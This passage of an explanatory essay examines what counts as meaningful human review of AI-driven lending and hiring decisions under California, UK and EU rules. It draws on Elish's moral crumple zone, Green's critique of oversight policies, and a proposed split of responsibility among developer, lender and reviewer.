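California's privacy regulator has rules on technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A decision is exempt if it has human involvement. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, this means the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

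The clerk would fail the second condition by reading only the score. The third condition may affect who reviews the files. The National Law Review expects relatively senior people to do the work, and they are more likely to have the authority but less likely to have time for 400 files. Many lenders may never face this test, because California's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial privacy law already covers. The test is more likely to matter to employers and landlords.

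### Choose between real review and open automation

None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate or review time, but 18 seconds is plainly too little to open a payslip and a bank statement. If a proper review takes six minutes, the clerk's two hours would cover 20 applications. Reviewing all 400 would take 40 hours and cost £800 a day at £20 an hour.

A UK lender could let the AI decide and have the clerk spend the same two hours on people who object. If the AI refuses 100 applicants and ten of them ask for a person, the clerk has 12 minutes for each. The other 90 get no human review, but they got no meaningful review under the old routine either, and now the lender has to tell them that a machine decided. This is more honest than the 18-second click, although Huq's doubt about appeals applies here too, because the people who object may not be those with the best cases.

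In the EU, the lender would first have to show that an exception applies. European regulators read "necessary for a contract" narrowly, so saving £800 a day may not be enough.

### Keep a record of the review

The ICO's draft tells organisations to record how a person was involved. A record with only a name, a time and the word "approved" would look the same whether the clerk studied the application or never opened it, so a useful record contains details that only a real review would produce.

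Suppose the AI recommends refusing an applicant because it puts their monthly income at £1,400. A good entry by the clerk would read: "Opened both payslips. AI counted one job; applicant has two, total £2,150. Granted 10:42." When the clerk agrees with the AI, the entry should be just as specific: "Bank statement confirms three missed payments. Applicant's letter explains one of them. Refused." The system can add the AI's version and recommendation, the documents the clerk opened, and the time the lender informed the applicant, to show that the review came first.

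The clerk has to write the reason. If the AI drafts it, the record shows only that the AI can generate an explanation. Choosing from a menu of standard reasons soon becomes another routine click. Writing two sentences takes time, which the lender must include in the six minutes.

Individual entries can still be false or careless, so the lender also needs evidence about the review process as a whole. It should record how many applications each reviewer handles per day, how often reviewers reverse recommended refusals and, separately, recommended grants, what training they have had, and how they perform on tests with planted errors that affect no real applicant. These records may count against the lender. If the log shows 400 decisions in two hours, well-written reasons will not convince a regulator that someone considered each one.

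### The moral crumple zone

A detailed record also makes it easier to blame the clerk. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can be held responsible for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system involved. Elish compares the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

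One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft lost lift, and within about four and a half minutes it hit the water. Much of the public discussion focused on why the crew had made such a basic mistake.

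The crew made serious mistakes, but the automation had left pilots little practice in handling the aircraft at high altitude, the problem Bainbridge had described in 1983. Elish argues that calling this "pilot error" leaves out the people who decided how pilots and automation would share the work.

Adding an approval step can create a crumple zone with very little effort. The lender puts the clerk's name on 400 decisions, and when a newspaper finds an applicant the lender wrongly refused, the log shows that the clerk approved the refusal. Blaming the clerk seems fair because the clerk had a working "reject" button.

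### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that the rules are part of the problem. He examined 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, stressing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input. All three depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concluded from experiments and field studies that people mostly cannot. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve with explanations or training.

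Green's second objection is that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a biased tool by saying that an official always makes the final decision, while the vendor can say that the tool only advises. The Wisconsin Supreme Court used somewhat similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing, with warnings about its limits, partly because judges remained free to disregard the score.

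Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that any human oversight it counts as a safeguard is effective. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it.

Others accept much of the evidence but would fix the rules. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers add people to automated systems without saying what those people are for. A person who corrects errors needs different support from one meant to treat applicants with dignity. They recommend that lawmakers specify the role and regulate the person and the machine as one system. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) assumes that overseers will fail and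 borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons.

The ICO's recruitment findings support both sides. The regulator had said for years that a token gesture was not enough, yet most of the employers it studied wrongly believed they had meaningful review, much as Green would predict. But under the current test, a manager's click does not count as meaningful review, so those employers must either review decisions properly or admit that the decisions are automated. This removes much of the false legitimacy that concerned Green, provided that someone checks how employers review decisions. The ICO found the problem by looking at how managers worked, which few regulators can do at every company.

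Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general, since reviewers with their own information have caught errors. Green's claim about the burden of proof is harder to rebut, because a company that relies on a reviewer is in the best position to test whether the reviewer works, and the test with 60 seeded errors would cost it very little. Democratic approval suits public agencies better than private lenders, but a lender could have its board, its regulator or its employees' representatives examine the evidence before launch.

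### Divide responsibility by control

The AI Act divides some duties between provider and deployer, and it requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It places no comparable duty on the reviewer personally. The division below extends that approach by holding each party responsible for what it could know and change.

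| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the AI works, what the screen can show, and what customers learn about its errors | Faults it could have prevented or disclosed, and checks it silently left to the reviewer |
| Deploying organisation | Whether to use the AI, and the reviewer's time, training, targets and authority | The decision itself, towards the person affected, and errors that the reviewer had no fair chance to catch |
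| Reviewer | Their own attention and honesty, within the time and information they have | Ignoring evidence they saw, skipping checks they had time for, and hiding doubts |

Suppose the AI reads an applicant's monthly income of £2,400 as £240 and the lender refuses the loan. If the developer knew that the AI misread scanned payslips and told nobody, most of the blame belongs to the developer. If the developer gave a clear warning and the lender still allowed its clerk only 18 seconds per application, most of the blame belongs to the lender. If the clerk had six minutes, noticed the mistake and refused the loan anyway to earn a bonus for finishing by noon, the clerk is to blame, along with the manager who set the bonus.

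In all three cases, the applicant should be able to go to the lender for a correction. A contract can let the lender recover its costs from the developer, but the applicant should not have to go from one company to the other. *AdTech 3.0* similarly argues that, in advertising, an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by handing the work to an AI agent. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company that sells scores may also owe duties directly to the applicant. The lender needs enough information from the developer to answer questions because, according to Rijo, the EU court ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they applied. They cannot refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret.

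To judge whether a clerk is at fault for missing an error, the lender can ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen and the same time would have caught it. The lender can test this by seeding files with known errors. If the clerk's colleagues miss 70% of misread payslips, one more miss is evidence of a problem with the screen or the schedule. If they catch 95% and this clerk catches 20%, the lender should talk to the clerk, and may find that the clerk gets the hardest files.

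Before the system goes live, the parties should agree on a document that lists each check and who performs it. If the developer writes "the reviewer compares income with the payslip" and the lender can't allow the six minutes this takes, they can see the problem before anyone is refused a loan. The clerk should also see the list and be able to refuse to sign for checks that the schedule doesn't allow time for.
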